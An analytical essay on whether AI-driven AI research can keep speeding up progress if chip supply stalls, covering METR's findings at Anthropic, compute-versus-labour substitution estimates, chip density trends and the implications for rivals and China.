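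But METR measured a company whose compute was still growing quickly. Training compute grew, though no faster than before, and the number of chips available for experiments grew too. The report therefore can't show how well AI researchers would do with a fixed supply of compute. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. METR's team also disagreed somewhat among themselves.

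Staff estimates suggest that something other than labour is already holding research back. People using Anthropic's strongest internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet progress had only doubled. People may overrate their own speed, but some gap is to be expected. *My picture of the present in AI* contains an earlier guess that making engineers 1.6 times as fast sped up AI progress by only 15 to 20 percent. Engineering is only one part of research labour, research also needs compute for experiments, and algorithms are only one source of progress.

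Humans could become the bottleneck as well. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling for such a situation. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and people do the rest, then even unlimited compute multiplies research capacity by at most

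*1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))*

σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the ceiling is tenfold if σ is near zero and 100-fold if it is 0.5. Either would be enough to offset a slowdown in chips, so this limit matters much less here than a shortage of experiments.

### Software on a fixed stock of chips

If the number of chips stopped growing altogether, algorithms could still improve, and better algorithms would make AI systems that do research more capable. Whether progress then sped up or faded would depend on how strongly each improvement helped produce the next one.

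Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers to estimate whether AI progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The first is how much algorithms improve for each increase in research effort, which they put at about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a better algorithm raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of test results. The third is how much a higher score adds to research effort. Progress keeps accelerating if the product is above 1, which they calculate would require research productivity to rise by at least 15 percent for each point on the index. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was about 9 percent and rising.

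On that estimate, progress would continue on fixed chips but gradually slow down. But the estimate dates from September 2026, and within a few months the productivity that Anthropic's staff reported had doubled. If their reports were accurate and the models gained less than about 4.5 points in that time, we would already have passed the threshold. This is only weak evidence, because individual productivity isn't the same as research output.

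The main disagreement is over how far labour can replace experiments. More and better researchers can choose experiments carefully and learn more from small ones, but eventually they have to test ideas at full scale. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from how four labs' mix of compute and staff changed between 2014 and 2024 as chips got cheaper relative to salaries. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58 (above 1 means that one can largely replace the other). When they counted how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of the largest model, the elasticity was about zero, which means that extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

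Both results are based on only 27 observations and the assumption that research compute was always a third of training compute, so neither deserves much confidence. But even the pessimistic result would have different implications if the supply of chips stopped growing. In the past, labs needed more compute for each realistic test because their best models kept getting larger. If the largest training runs stay the same size, the same chips allow the same number of realistic tests every year. Progress would then resemble ordinary research in a laboratory of fixed size, where ideas get harder to find but each experiment doesn't require more resources.

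The history of algorithmic progress is a further reason for doubt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it reconstructs, at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help more as models get larger, so these gains would have been much smaller with fixed compute. However, the finding covers only the first stage of training, which leaves out the methods behind reasoning models, and two past discoveries are weak evidence about future ones.

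Some gains would also run out, such as those from using more of a chip's peak speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts as AI quickly improves the parts of training that are easy to check, then slower progress when the remaining parts hold everything back. It is therefore quite likely that software could keep improving for several years on a fixed stock of chips, but much less likely that it could do so for decades.

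### From better software to better chips

AI could also loosen the limit on hardware. The research group Forethought separates gains from software, chip technology and chip production, which differ mainly in how long they take. A lab can use a better training method on its existing chips within weeks or months. A better chip has to be designed, tested and manufactured first. Making many more chips requires new fabs and machines, and the physical work involved limits how much time AI can save.

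During a plateau in fab spending, better chip technology would be especially valuable because it gets more compute from the same number of wafers. If wafer output grows by 5 percent a year and computing power per unit of wafer area grows by 20 percent, new AI compute grows 1.26-fold a year. If AI doubled the yearly improvement in chips to 40 percent, new compute would grow 1.47-fold, close to the example's 1.5-fold. Physical limits would eventually end these gains, but AI could first remove some of the overhead in today's designs.

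Increasing chip production takes money as well as time. More capable AI can bring in more revenue, and its owners can spend the profits on more chips. A plateau would most likely end this way.

### Who could keep up

Slower growth would make a lead in chips last longer. A developer with a tenth of a rival's compute and equally good algorithms needs about a year to reach the rival's present level if effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year, a year and a half if it grows 4.5-fold, and three years if it grows 2.1-fold. The leader also advances more slowly, so the gap in ability stays the same, but the smaller developer takes longer to match each advance.

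Companies with small budgets would also wait longer for a given ability to become affordable. If computing per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls 100-fold in a little over three years. If algorithmic progress slowed to 1.43-fold a year, the same fall would take between six and seven years. Companies that can't afford the best model would then be using much older abilities. But the price of the largest training systems would rise more slowly, so more companies, and certainly more governments, could still afford them.

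Secrets would become more valuable as hardware stopped determining the pace of AI progress. A rival that learns a training method can copy it in days, which it can't do with a hundred thousand chips. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence partly because it might give others "a roadmap" to go faster. Measures that protect only the supply of chips would not keep such information from rivals. If *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right, though, a stolen method would be less useful to a country with few chips, since the best methods work better at large scale.

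China would benefit from a stalled leading edge, but slowly. Its fabs can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines, and estimates for TSMC's later nodes suggest that N2 fits a little under three times as much logic into the same area. With density growing at the present 7 percent a year, the leading edge would take about 15 years to open another gap of that size. Each improvement by Chinese chipmakers therefore does more to close the gap than it did when density doubled every two or three years.

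China still lacks the machines to catch up soon. If it has working EUV machines by 2030, as Patel expects, and then takes as long as ASML did to reach mass production, large Chinese output would come in the mid-2030s. Until then, China could add older, less efficient chips in large numbers if it could also make enough high-bandwidth memory. Even if leading-edge chipmaking stopped advancing, export controls on chipmaking machines would therefore probably remain effective into the 2030s, but controls on individual chips would become less effective as China's best chips came closer to the ones it can't buy.
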